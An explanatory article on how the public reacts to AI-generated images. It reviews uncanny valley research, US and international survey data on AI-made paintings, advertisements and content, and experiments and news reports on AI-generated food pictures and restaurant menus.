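# How the public reacts to AI-generated images, and why many people call them uncanny

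## What "uncanny" means and how reactions to images are measured

AI-generated images are pictures or videos that a generative model produces wholly or mostly by itself, usually from a written instruction. They became cheap and easy to make around 2022, when several text-to-image programs opened to the public. Companies, sports clubs, local councils and individuals now use them in advertisements, posters, menus and messages. Some people reject the images or their use, many do not mind, and some enjoy them and make their own. Those who dislike them often call them "uncanny". Psychologists and robot designers use that word for a particular eerie feeling, while most other people use it more loosely.

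Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the written instruction. The network learns what pictures tend to look like, but developers don't give it rules of anatomy, spelling or physics. This is the usual explanation for the best-known faults, such as hands with too many fingers, lettering that resembles writing but spells nothing, and skin as smooth as plastic. In video, objects may change shape or number from one frame to the next. Harrison (2025), in *Climbing Out of the Uncanny Valley*, asked the image generator Adobe Firefly for a plain icon of a person climbing out of a valley and got a figure with three arms and four hands. Newer generators make fewer such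 mistakes. Ramaswamy and Chockler, in *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces*, write that faces from large models such as FLUX show no visible sign of their origin at first glance.

### Mori's curve

The idea of an uncanny valley comes from a short essay published in 1970 by Masahiro Mori, who taught robotics at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation, describes a graph. The horizontal axis shows how closely a thing resembles a human, and the vertical axis shows how much affinity an observer feels for it, which can be negative.

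An industrial robot is near the origin of Mori's curve because it has an arm but no face or legs, and people feel little affinity for it. A toy robot, with a face, a torso and limbs, is halfway up the first hill, and children grow attached to it. The curve drops steeply after the top of that hill. Mori puts a realistic prosthetic hand, with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints, near the bottom. Someone who shakes it expects a living hand but feels a cold, limp grip, and their affinity turns negative. The curve then climbs to a second peak, where Mori puts healthy people.

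Two refinements in Mori's essay matter for pictures. Mori thought movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. His example was a robot whose mechanical smile turns creepy at half speed. He also thought the setting affects how people react. A bunraku puppet, used in traditional Japanese theatre, looks less real up close than the prosthetic hand, yet audiences warm to it because they sit at a distance and become absorbed in the play.

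Mori guessed that the uncanny feeling comes from an instinct for self-preservation that protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses. He advised designers to stop at the first peak.

Mori did not test any of this. He told Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, that he had disliked wax figures since childhood and that the electronic prosthetic hands of the time gave him the same feeling. He also told Kageki that the valley was an intuition, meant more as advice to robot designers than as a scientific statement. Later writers have often treated it as almost a natural law, which *No Place for Robots* criticises.

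Mori's word for the vertical axis, *shinwakan*, has no direct English equivalent. According to *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015), translators have variously used familiarity, likability and affinity. The negative end, *bukimi*, translates fairly clearly as eeriness. But low likability is not the same as eeriness, since a viewer can dislike a picture because it is dull or ugly without finding it eerie.

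### What later research found

Whether the valley exists depends a good deal on which version of the claim is meant. Kätsyri and colleagues first looked at the simplest version, in which liking dips just short of full realism however human likeness is increased. One of the eight studies they counted on this point found the dip. Most studies found that people liked things better as they became more humanlike. The review also found no support for Mori's claim about movement, although very few studies had tested it.

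*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) reached a more favourable result. It pooled 72 studies and found an average effect of about one standard deviation, which is large by the conventions of psychology. Distorted faces produced the largest effect. This helps explain the disagreement, since a distorted face need not be halfway between robot and human. Diel and colleagues counted at least seven different meanings that researchers have given the effect, of which Mori's curve is only one.

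It is still unclear whether the uncanny valley exists for robots, the original subject of the idea. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, found that liking rose with human likeness and then levelled off. Hardly any of the robots looked human enough to fall where the dip in liking is predicted, so the data could neither confirm nor refute it. Virtual characters cover more of the range of human likeness. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, another meta-analysis, found that characters of medium realism seemed eerier than both crude and highly realistic ones. The medium-realism characters typically had odd eyes, rigid expressions and over-smooth skin.

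Mismatch has the best support of the proposed causes. On this explanation, a thing becomes eerie when some of its features look more real than others, or when a realistic face has one unusual feature. Kätsyri and colleagues counted four studies of uneven realism, all of which supported the explanation, and four of unusual features, three of which did. In two experiments, for example, people reacted worst when the eyes differed most in realism from the rest of the face. The explanation suits AI-generated images well because a generator can put a malformed hand on a figure that otherwise passes for a photograph.

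*Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) compared nine classes of theory about uncanniness in one experiment. 136 people rated ten kinds of picture for eeriness and coldness. Some pictures showed human faces with the eyes and mouth upside down, and others showed cats and houses altered in a similar way. Participants rated all three as eerier than the normal versions, and the effect was strongest for humans and weakest for houses.

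One of the two most successful theories correctly predicted eight of the nine significant results. It holds that people learn how the parts of familiar things fit together and then notice small departures from the usual arrangement, above all in faces, which they know best. The researchers concede that the score depends partly on which predictions they chose to test. Still, the result for houses suggests that a picture can look eerie with no person in it, and later research has examined the eeriness of AI-made pictures of food.

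Another common explanation is that people feel uneasy when they cannot tell which category something belongs to, such as human or robot, or living or dead. The evidence for this is weaker. Kätsyri and colleagues found only two usable studies of whether hard-to-place faces are also disliked, and neither supported the idea. In Diel and MacDorman's experiment, the basic version of the theory predicted three of the nine results, the lowest score of any they counted. They also point out that a skeleton is uncanny even though everyone knows what it is.

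Another explanation, closer to Mori's own guess, is that odd skin or a strange posture sets off a defence that evolved against infection. Diekhof, Kastner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The uncanny valley effect and immune activation in virtual reality* by measuring an antibody in saliva. Their 66 participants approached computer-generated figures at a virtual bus stop and held eye contact until each one smiled. One group met cartoon figures, another met realistic ones, and a third met figures with crossed eyes, twisted bodies and smiles that did not reach the eyes. The antibody rose only in the third group, and the rise did not correlate with how eerie people said the figures were. Their bodies seem to have reacted to something, but it is not clear that this reaction was related to the eerie feeling. Disease avoidance also does not explain why a house can seem eerie.

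The last explanation concerns whether something seems to have a mind. In one of the studies in the Kätsyri review, people found machines unnerving when they seemed able to feel, and humans unnerving when they seemed unable to. Diel and MacDorman did not test this idea, but they note that other researchers have reproduced the finding for machines. This explanation probably matters more for a talking figure in a video than for a still picture of a landscape or a meal.

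### Three complaints in one word

When people call an AI-generated image uncanny, they may mean something that has little to do with Mori's valley. Separating three possible meanings helps sort the evidence, but this is a working distinction, not one based on an established theory.

The first possible complaint is that the image looks wrong. The viewer sees a bent wrist, a dead stare or a shadow that falls the wrong way. They would object to the same flaw in a painting or a film, and a better image would remove the complaint. Most uncanny valley research is about this kind of reaction. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* reports that seeing an image for a twentieth of a second is enough to produce it.

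A viewer may also like an image until a caption or a friend reveals that AI made it. *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women* cites research showing that people generally prefer AI-made pictures of food to photographs, but that this preference weakens once they know the source. If knowing the source causes the change, falsely labeling a real photograph as AI-made should produce some of the same reaction.

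The remaining complaint is about the decision to use AI. Some people think that a company should have paid an illustrator, or that it is passing off cheap work as something better. Much of the anger at Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advertisements was about this. The objection applies even if the picture is flawless, and a person can hold it without seeing the picture.

In practice the three overlap. A sixth finger looks wrong and also shows the viewer that AI made the image. A viewer who already disapproves of AI may look for such faults. Mori's prosthetic hand is also a mixed case, since he describes the eerie feeling as beginning when a person *realises* that a hand which looked real is artificial. As visible faults become rarer, knowing that AI made an image and disapproving of AI will probably account for a larger share of the complaints. Harrison similarly expects unease to shift from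 obvious glitches towards excessive polish and doubts about authenticity and intent.

### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys record what people say they think of AI-generated images or would do about them. A well-designed survey can represent a whole country. But respondents often answer without seeing an image, so they have to imagine one, and some will picture the mangled hands that image generators produced in 2022. People are also poor at predicting whether they would stop buying a product.

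In experiments, people rate actual images. Researchers usually measure uncanniness with an eeriness rating, a score for how strange or unsettling an image feels. Ratings from viewers who do not know how an image was made come closest to isolating the complaint that it looks wrong. Researchers can then add a disclosure label, a notice that AI made the image, and see how the ratings change.

What a study measures depends on the question it asks viewers. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, viewers rated AI-generated images 3.58 out of 5 for realism on average and human-made ones 4.22, but a picture can look unrealistic without being eerie. The 72 studies that Diel and colleagues pooled used 39 different measures of feeling, from "eerie" to "likable". When images are labelled as AI-generated, viewers who disapprove of AI may also tick "eerie" to express their disapproval.

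Ratings can also miss reactions that viewers cannot report, as the saliva experiment suggests. Ramaswamy and Chockler cite a study in which brain activity differed between real and AI-made faces, although the viewers could do little better than guess when telling them apart. People in an experiment also look closely at pictures they might otherwise scroll past in a second.

Measuring behaviour avoids that problem, because people do not know that anyone is studying their taste in images. The common measure for online advertisements is the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement is shown. An advertisement that appears 10,000 times and gets 80 clicks has a rate of 0.8 per cent. The rate does not show why people clicked or did not. They may click on an image because it is attractive or because it is bizarre, and the great majority who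 do not click may have disliked it or never noticed it. Many will not have known that AI was involved, so a good click-through rate is weak evidence that they would approve of its use.

Online comments give people's reasons in their own words, and are often the only evidence of what people object to in a particular case. But they come mostly from people who felt strongly enough to write, and one angry person can post twenty times. Some companies use software to classify large numbers of posts as positive, neutral or negative and calculate a sentiment score. The software can misclassify sarcastic posts, and the score measures the tone of posts rather than public opinion.

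Many hostile comments use the phrase "AI slop" for AI-generated content that the writer considers careless, cheap or unwanted. "Slop" is an old word for kitchen waste and pig feed. Users of internet forums began to apply it to AI-made material after the first popular image generators appeared in 2022. It reached a wider public in May 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison promoted it on his blog as a counterpart to "spam". Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025. Someone who types it under a council's poster may be objecting to a six-fingered hand, the use of AI, or the council's failure to hire an artist, but sentiment analysis would classify all three complaints simply as negative.

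## What people tell surveys about AI-made paintings and advertisements

A survey can separate complaints that hostile comments mix together. In June 2025 the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked people about a picture they had no reason to find ugly or strange. The question, printed in its *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, began "Imagine you see a painting you really like", and asked how respondents would react if they later found out AI had made it. The possible answers were "like the painting more, like the painting less or not change your views".

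In Pew's survey of 5,023 US adults, 49% said they would like the painting less and 48% said their view would not change. About 3% would like it more or did not answer. The one-point difference between the two larger groups is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses and weights the answers to match the adult population, so the country as a whole is probably about evenly split.

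Respondents had to imagine a painting they already liked, so their answers must be about learning the source or disapproving of AI, not about flaws like bad hands or dead eyes. The question does not separate these two reasons. One person may feel that the picture means less without a painter behind it, while another may be thinking of the artists whose work went into the training data. The word "painting" probably also affects the answers because it suggests something to hang on a wall, and people may care less who or what made the picture on a takeaway menu.

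Pew asked about six other situations in the same way. In each one, respondents learned only afterwards that AI had played a part.

| What AI had a part in | Would feel more negative | View would not change |
|---|---|---|
| A political candidate's speech | 71% | 25% |
| A decision on a loan | 57% | 35% |
| A news article | 56% | 36% |
| A painting | 49% | 48% |
| A doctor's recommended treatment | 45% | 41% |
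| A customer service conversation | 41% | 53% |
| A song | 38% | 58% |

The speech drew the worst reaction even though AI had only helped write it, while the painting in Pew's question was made entirely by AI. Part of the reason may be that Pew asked whether people would think less of the candidate, not of the speech. Voters also expect a speech to show what a politician thinks, and readers need a news article to be accurate, whereas a painting does not have to be true. Why a song bothers fewer people than a painting does is less obvious.

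Among adults under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those 65 and older. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%. White adults objected to the painting more often (54%) than Asian (49%), Hispanic (40%) or Black adults (34%), although the Asian figure covers only English speakers. The four groups came in the same order on the news article, so the difference is not limited to art. Race cannot explain the age gap, because younger Americans are less likely to be white than older ones, which should make them object less.

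Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, the main report on the same survey, found that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but only 12% were very or extremely confident that they could. Since 49% would like a painting less if they learned that AI had made it, at least 27% of the public want to be able to tell even though knowing would not lower their opinion of the painting. Some of them were probably thinking of faked news footage.

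### Advertisements

The polling company Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 US adults from 4 to 11 May 2026. *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 79% said they had seen advertisements that looked AI-made in the past 30 days. This figure reflects what people suspected. They will have missed the convincing AI-made advertisements and may have suspected some ordinary retouched photographs. So when they gave their opinion of AI in advertising, many were probably picturing advertisements with visible faults.

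The main question in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) was "How do you feel about businesses using artificial intelligence to create ads?" Respondents chose from five answers, from very positive to very negative. Of these respondents, 49% answered negatively, 32% chose the neutral middle and 19% answered positively. Negative answers were the most common, but slightly more than half of the respondents were neutral or positive.

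Gallup then asked whether three uses of AI were acceptable if the business clearly disclosed them. Three-quarters accepted AI for brainstorming or early drafts, and 53% accepted it for the final text, images or video, but 62% called it unacceptable for creating people or voices. Adults under 30 were stricter on every use. EMARKETER's *Gen Z's AI ad skepticism puts brand authenticity under the microscope* reports that 31% of them rejected AI for drafting, 60% for the final content and 73% for creating people or voices.

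*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and also found more support for AI that adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, than for AI that takes over human judgement. Only eight of those studies were about art and design, so the finding comes mostly from other fields.

Gallup's question does not distinguish between the possible reasons for the strong objection to artificial people. Respondents may have been thinking of models and actors losing work, of companies copying real people's faces, or of customers being fooled. They may also have found such figures creepy, which would fit the experiments in which distorted faces produced the largest uncanny effect.

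Negative views of AI in advertising were most common among adults under 30, at 66%. The share fell to 51% among people aged 30 to 44 and 38% among those aged 45 to 59, then rose to 46% among those aged 60 and over.

Views also differed by party, with 59% of Democrats negative, compared with 49% of independents and 36% of Republicans. This is surprising because the parties hardly differ on AI in general. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Gallup links the gap on advertising to Republicans' greater trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. That seems likely, since the question is as much about businesses as about AI. Even so, majorities of all three groups disapproved of artificial people and voices.

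### How the wording changes the answer

Among the same people surveyed in the same week, 53% accept AI for final content in advertising and 49% feel negative about it. A company that wanted to use AI in its advertising could quote the first figure, and an illustrators' union the second.

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when we compare the negative answers to each question. If 53% find AI-made final content acceptable, no more than 47% can find it unacceptable, which is close to the 49% who feel negative about it. The first question had a neutral option, which 32% chose, while the second was about whether the practice was acceptable. If everyone who was positive or neutral on the first question had answered "acceptable" on the second, the total would have been 51%, close to Gallup's 53%. These totals don't prove that individuals answered this way. Some people who dislike the practice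 surely tolerate it, and some neutral people may have called it unacceptable.

The two questions also measure different things, because feelings are a matter of taste, while asking whether something is "acceptable" is closer to asking whether it should be allowed. Someone can find a radio jingle irritating without thinking the station should be banned from playing it.

The acceptance question also differs in specifying that the business clearly says it used AI, which removes the complaint about being fooled. A respondent who objects to being fooled could call disclosed use acceptable and still feel negative about advertising as it is. According to ContentGrip's *AI research shows consumer trust in AI search is falling in 2026* (2026), only 20% of organisations always tell their audiences when they use AI, and 33% never do. Gallup's figures do not show how much the condition raised acceptance.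 To find out, pollsters would have to ask a random half of the sample about disclosed use and the other half about undisclosed use.

The two questions also cover different material. "Create ads" could include inventing a smiling family, which most people reject. "Final text, images or videos" covers both slogans and photographs, and a person might mind one but not the other. So neither figure measures acceptance of AI-generated images alone.

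Other pollsters have used more leading wording. Gartner's *Marketing Survey Finds 50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI* (2026) found that half of respondents preferred brands that keep generative AI out of what consumers see, but the question didn't ask them to weigh that preference against price or quality. A global poll by Harris, reported by Marketing Brew, found that 78% of consumers think AI makes advertisements feel less authentic, and the same share find brands "cringey" when they over-use it. The second result is not very informative because "over-use" already implies that the brand uses AI too much.

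### Other countries

In spring 2026 the media-monitoring company Meltwater published *Trust in the Age of Generative AI*, a survey by the pollster YouGov of 9,869 adults in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. YouGov surveyed at least 1,050 people in each country online between 26 February and 5 March. The report's averages are across all seven countries.

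Acceptance of generative AI depended heavily on the setting. It was 53% in entertainment, 47% in product advertising and 44% in educational material, but only 28% in influencer marketing, 21% in news reporting and 18% in political advertising. Americans likewise mind AI more in journalism and politics than in art. Influencer marketing is also advertising, yet far fewer people accepted AI there than in product advertising. An influencer's recommendation depends on followers believing that a real person likes the product.

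When YouGov asked about the type of content instead, respondents were less tolerant. Only 38% were comfortable with generative AI creating images, while 52% were uncomfortable. For video, the figures were 31% and 57%. In the United States, 31% were comfortable with AI-made images, far below the 53% of Americans who accepted AI for final advertising content in the Gallup survey. The two surveys used different samples and different questions. Gallup asked what businesses may do and included a condition about disclosure, while YouGov asked how people felt without specifying a use.

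The same effect appears within the YouGov survey, in its questions about trust in brands. When asked how their trust would change if they knew AI had generated a brand's content, 32% said they would trust the brand less and 15% said more. The other options included no change and "it depends on how the AI is used". But when YouGov listed situations and asked which would reduce trust, 59% selected a brand's failure to disclose AI and 49% selected replacing human creators entirely. A report could therefore cite this survey as evidence that about a third of consumers would trust a brand less, or that well over half would.

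The United Kingdom was usually the most hostile country. Only 29% of people there were comfortable with AI-made images, and 42% would trust a brand less if AI had made its content, compared with 34% in the United States and 30% in Germany. Australians were more relaxed, and 22% would trust such a brand more, the highest share of the seven countries.

General enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to what people think of AI-made pictures. Germany had the largest share of people who were excited about a future with more generative AI, at 56%, compared with around a quarter in the United Kingdom and the United States. Yet only 24% of Germans were comfortable with AI-made video, one of the lowest figures in the survey.

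YouGov also asked what worried people about AI in content creation. Fake news and scams came first, at 73%. Difficulty in telling human from AI content worried 67%, copying without credit 58%, and lost work for writers and artists 57%. The worry about creative jobs ranged from 48% in France to 69% in the United Kingdom. Only 43% thought the content might lack creativity or a human perspective. No option concerned how the content looks, so the survey cannot show how many people find AI-generated images eerie.

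### Has opinion changed?

Only a question repeated in the same words can show a trend, and Pew has not yet repeated its painting question. The closest long series asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned:

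| Year | All US adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

The national figure rose sharply between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and has barely moved since. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the rise from 50% to 52% may be chance. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the 2021 question had a longer introduction, about computer programs that learn to recognise speech or pictures. The 2022 question left this out and the result was nearly the same, so the change in wording does not explain the later jump.

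Young adults were the least worried age group in 2021. Their concern has risen by 16 points since 2024, while the oldest group's has stayed the same.

Gallup's surveys show a different trend for the public as a whole but a similar one for young adults. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, before rising to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

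There is less evidence of a trend in opinions of AI-made advertising. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, and the research firm Sonata Insights surveyed consumers and advertising executives in 2024 and again for a report in 2026. MarketingProfs' *AI Ads* reports that 82% of executives in the later survey believed young consumers felt positive about AI-generated advertisements, but only 45% of those consumers did, a gap of 37 points, up from 32 in the earlier survey. In Beet.TV's *Gen AI Ads* (2026), Sonata's founder, Debra Aho Williamson, says the researchers had expected young people to warm to such advertisements as they saw more of them. The gap could have widened because executives became more optimistic, so it does not by itself show that consumers became less positive.

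The 45% is more than double Gallup's 19%, and age cannot explain the gap. EMARKETER's *AI ads win over millennials, but Gen Z still isn't convinced* (2026) describes the sample as 505 US consumers aged 16 to 43, and in Gallup's survey people under 45 were more negative than average. Comparing the two figures directly might suggest a dramatic change in opinion, but the difference probably comes only from the questions and samples.

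### Why young adults object most

Adults under 30 use AI the most and dislike its pictures the most, though how odd this seems depends partly on which age groups are compared. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49. In both groups, 34% use them to create or edit images or videos, compared with 5% of people aged 65 and over. Yet in Gallup's survey, adults aged 30 to 44 were 15 points less negative about AI in advertising than those under 30. Making AI images therefore does not stop people from objecting to them, but it does not explain why they object either.

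General worry about AI does not explain the age gap over the painting well. In June 2025, when under-30s were much more likely than older people to turn against the painting, 47% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 56% of the oldest group. On other questions, young people do seem more worried. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults in which 57% of those aged 18 to 25 thought AI very risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. But that 13-point gap is less than half the 30-point gap over the painting. In the seven-country YouGov survey, young people were also more excited about generative AI, at 45% of those aged 18 to 24 compared with 31% of those aged 55 and over.

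Commentators often cite fear for jobs as the explanation, but young adults are no more likely than other people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park report that 73% of under-30s think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64. A CBS News/YouGov poll in May 2026 found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect a reduction. Marco Marabelli, a professor of computer information systems quoted by Bentley University, suggests that students and young professionals are afraid companies will replace them with AI. He adds that they also care more about the electricity and water that data centres use.

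These questions are about the whole country, and a person of 22 has more to lose from a bad job market than one of 60, so the explanation could still hold in a narrower form, as a fear about one's own career. Some evidence counts against a version specific to creative careers. The AI Public Opinion Tracker at the University of South Carolina found in December 2025 that people in creative and knowledge-based industries used AI more, and were more optimistic about it, than those in manual, service and caring work. But the creative group included marketing and entertainment staff as well as artists, so the result may hide a good deal of anger among illustrators.

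Distrust of companies probably explains part of the reaction to advertising. Gallup found that the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year. Politics may add a little, since young Americans lean Democratic. But if the share of Democrats were 20 points higher among under-30s than among over-60s, and the share of Republicans 20 points lower, the party difference would account for less than 5 points of the 20-point age gap on advertising. Neither explanation explains much of the reaction to the painting, because Pew's question mentions no company.

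Young people may also notice AI-generated images more often. In the YouGov survey, 80% of those aged 18 to 24 thought they could spot AI content, compared with 40% of those aged 55 and over. Young people may have recognized more bad examples, or they may be wrongly blaming AI for more of what they dislike. Either could affect their view of advertising, but this is a weaker explanation for their view of the painting, because everyone likes the picture at first and then learns its source.

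The explanation that best fits the painting is that young adults worry more about what AI does to creativity. Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of under-30s expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, against about four in ten of those aged 65 and over. Some also report this effect in their own use. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 20% of under-30s said chatbots hurt their creativity, while 25% said they helped. Among chatbot users, about 30% of under-30s reported harm, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 9% of the oldest group. Attitudes to music follow a similar pattern. An Angus Reid Forum USA survey of 1,007 adults found that 55% preferred artists not to use AI, rising to 71% in Gen Z, roughly those born since 1997.

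So far, the similarity is only between averages for age groups, which don't show whether the young people who worry about creativity are the same ones who would think less of the painting. Pew asked the same panel both questions in June 2025, so comparing individual answers would test this directly.

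## Pictures of food: an experiment on eeriness

Most surveys of opinion about AI-generated images do not show people any. In an experiment published in the journal *Appetite* in 2025, researchers showed people AI-generated pictures of food and asked how eerie they looked. Food is a useful test because it has no lifeless faces or hands with the wrong number of fingers to make the pictures eerie.

The experiment began with a pilot in which 12 people rated 99 AI-generated pictures of food. In the main part, 95 participants rated 38 images for eeriness, warmth and realism. Six of the images were highly realistic, six were unrealistic, 20 were in between, and six showed rotten food.

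If Mori's curve applies to food, the eeriest pictures should be those that look almost real, such as a bowl of noodles that could pass for a photograph except that the noodles grow out of the bowl. An obviously fake pizza should bother people no more than a toy robot does, and a fully convincing one should look like ordinary pizza.

Participants did find errors in the AI-generated food eerie, according to the summary in a later experiment on the same subject, *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* (Diel, Pimpini and colleagues, 2026). This agrees with the earlier finding that a distorted house can look eerie with nobody in the picture. The *Appetite* experiment also found an association between eeriness and the personality trait food neophobia.

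### Food neophobia and rotten food

Food neophobia is a reluctance to try unfamiliar food. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, the Food Neophobia Scale. People say how far they agree with each of ten statements, for example that they distrust new foods or won't eat something if they don't know what is in it.

The link suggests that the reaction is partly about eating. If a flawed picture were eerie only because viewers notice a broken pattern, fussy eaters should react much like everyone else. Someone who hates not knowing what is in their food has an extra reason to dislike a burrito with an unidentifiable filling. But this is only a correlation, and people who are wary of new food may find any unfamiliar dish strange, including a foreign dish in an ordinary photograph.

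*Can you eat it?* (2012), an older paper on food, suggests that unidentifiable food might be unpleasant because people need to sort things into safe and dangerous, and so may dislike whatever they cannot sort. The paper describes experiments in which Yamada and colleagues blended pictures of real, cartoon and stuffed-toy faces. People liked the hard-to-classify blends least, and blends of different dogs gave similar results. This explanation did poorly in the wider research on uncanniness, but it may suit food better than faces, because people have to decide whether food is safe to eat.

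The pictures of rotten food test a different explanation, that flawed images set off the disgust that protects people from disease. Everyone recognises rotten food and knows why to avoid it. If flawed AI-generated food and rotten food get similar ratings, disgust could explain both, but the similarity would not prove it, because people can call two things eerie for different reasons. If the AI-generated food seems eerie in a way that rotten food does not, disgust cannot be the whole explanation.

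Diel and colleagues' later experiment gives some evidence against the disgust explanation. They expected people to see small flaws as signs of spoilage and so rate AI-generated food as less healthy. On 100-point scales, 87 participants rated 60 pairs of images, each with an AI-generated picture and a photograph of similar food. The average healthiness ratings for the two kinds of image differed by less than a tenth of a point. However, people may judge healthiness mostly by the kind of food, considering lettuce healthy and ice cream unhealthy whether or not they look spoiled.

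In this experiment, food neophobia did not predict ratings of realism, willingness to eat, calories or healthiness. Participants did not rate eeriness, so the result does not contradict the *Appetite* finding. But it does make neophobia a less promising explanation of why AI-generated pictures of food make people less willing to eat it.

### A similar test with other images

Kishnani (2025) looked for the same effect in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also called *The Uncanny Valley*. Kishnani used Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 image generator, to make pictures at five levels of realism, and fifty-six people ranked them by "strangeness". Highly realistic and clearly stylised pictures caused little concern, while those in the middle made people uncomfortable.

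The thesis also compared the generated pictures with real ones using two automatic measures, the Fréchet and Kernel Inception Distances. For both, a neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers describing its visual features, and a formula calculates how far apart the two sets are. Both measures correlated strongly with people's judgements. Kishnani suggests using them to measure realism, which differs from eeriness.

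The two experiments broadly agree that people find nearly right pictures the most unsettling, but the agreement is loose because participants answered different questions in each. A ranking shows which picture people found strangest but not how strange it was, so the top picture might be only slightly odd. Kishnani also defined the five levels by their place on the uncanny valley curve, so the result depends on how well the chosen pictures fit those places.

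Both experiments were small, and having few pictures is as much of a problem as having few participants. The *Appetite* experiment used six unrealistic images, so one unusually ugly dish would make up a sixth of that group. Diel and colleagues also criticise it for not properly pairing AI-generated and real food. Without such pairs, a difference that seems to come from realism may come from the dishes themselves, since some people dislike foods such as herring even in a good photograph. Kishnani's image experiment was partly a project for a course on deep learning, and it tested a single generator. The generators in both studies are also older than those available in 2026.

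### When AI-generated food looks better than real food

Flawed pictures may be eerie, but Califano and Spence (2024) found in *Assessing the visual appeal of real/AI-generated food images* that viewers can still prefer AI-generated images of food to real ones when they do not know the source. The University of Oxford's press release about the study, *AI-generated food images look tastier than real ones* (2024), attributes the appeal of the AI-generated images to features such as symmetry, glossiness and lighting.

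Diel and colleagues found the opposite two years later. On average, their participants rated the AI-generated pictures 11 points lower for realism than the photographs and 3 points lower for willingness to eat. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the disagreement. In 14 of the 60 pairs, people thought the AI-generated picture looked more real than the photograph, and in 11 of those 14 they were also more willing to eat the food in it. In 40 of the other 46 pairs, they were less willing to eat the AI-generated food. A researcher who chose mostly pictures like the 14 would conclude that AI makes food look more appetizing.

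Lower realism also seems to explain most of the lost appetite. Across the pairs, each 10 points of realism went with about 2 points of willingness to eat. At that rate, an 11-point shortfall in realism would account for a little over 2 of the 3 points lost. The researchers did not vary realism while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot say that it caused the difference, and a picture may instead seem more real because it is appetising.

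### Menus in Canada and the United States

In the late summer of 2026, many people began posting pictures of restaurant menus they thought were AI-generated. Creative Bloq's *AI is killing folk graphic design* collected some of the comments. One person said the food looked radioactive, and another couldn't focus on a menu because all of it was AI. A third would have preferred an old photograph, or no picture at all, to a deli's new images.

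News organisations soon found similar pictures in several cities. *Appalling AI menu pictures keep going viral* (Mack, 2026) describes a visitor to a Hollywood night market who saw stall after stall with pictures of loaded fries, taquitos and smoothies that at first seemed real. *AI ‘slop’ is dominating menus* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Canadian diners were sharing photographs of over-shiny sandwiches and circular shrimp. *‘Off-putting’ or ‘a fine tool’?* (Syed, 2026) describes pictures of burgers with weird patterns on their buns in Chicago and its suburbs.

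Glossiness now counts against these pictures, although it was one of the features that made AI-generated food appealing in 2024. Perhaps people have learned to see it as a sign of AI. The kind of food may matter too. Califano and Spence found that people were more likely to recognise an AI-generated picture when the food was highly processed, and burgers and loaded fries are common on the menus that people complain about.

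Unlike the participants in the experiments, the people making these complaints are deciding where to eat, so their reactions can affect a restaurant's sales. The complaints also concern pictures that businesses are using in 2026, so some menus still show odd-looking dishes even though image generators have improved.

These comments, like others online, cannot show how common the reaction is, because posts about menus that look fine don't go viral. In most cases the diners only suspect that AI made the picture. The person who called the food radioactive was objecting to how it looked. Another, who vowed never to eat anywhere with "generic AI menus", may have been objecting to AI itself, and the vow does not show that a restaurant lost a customer.

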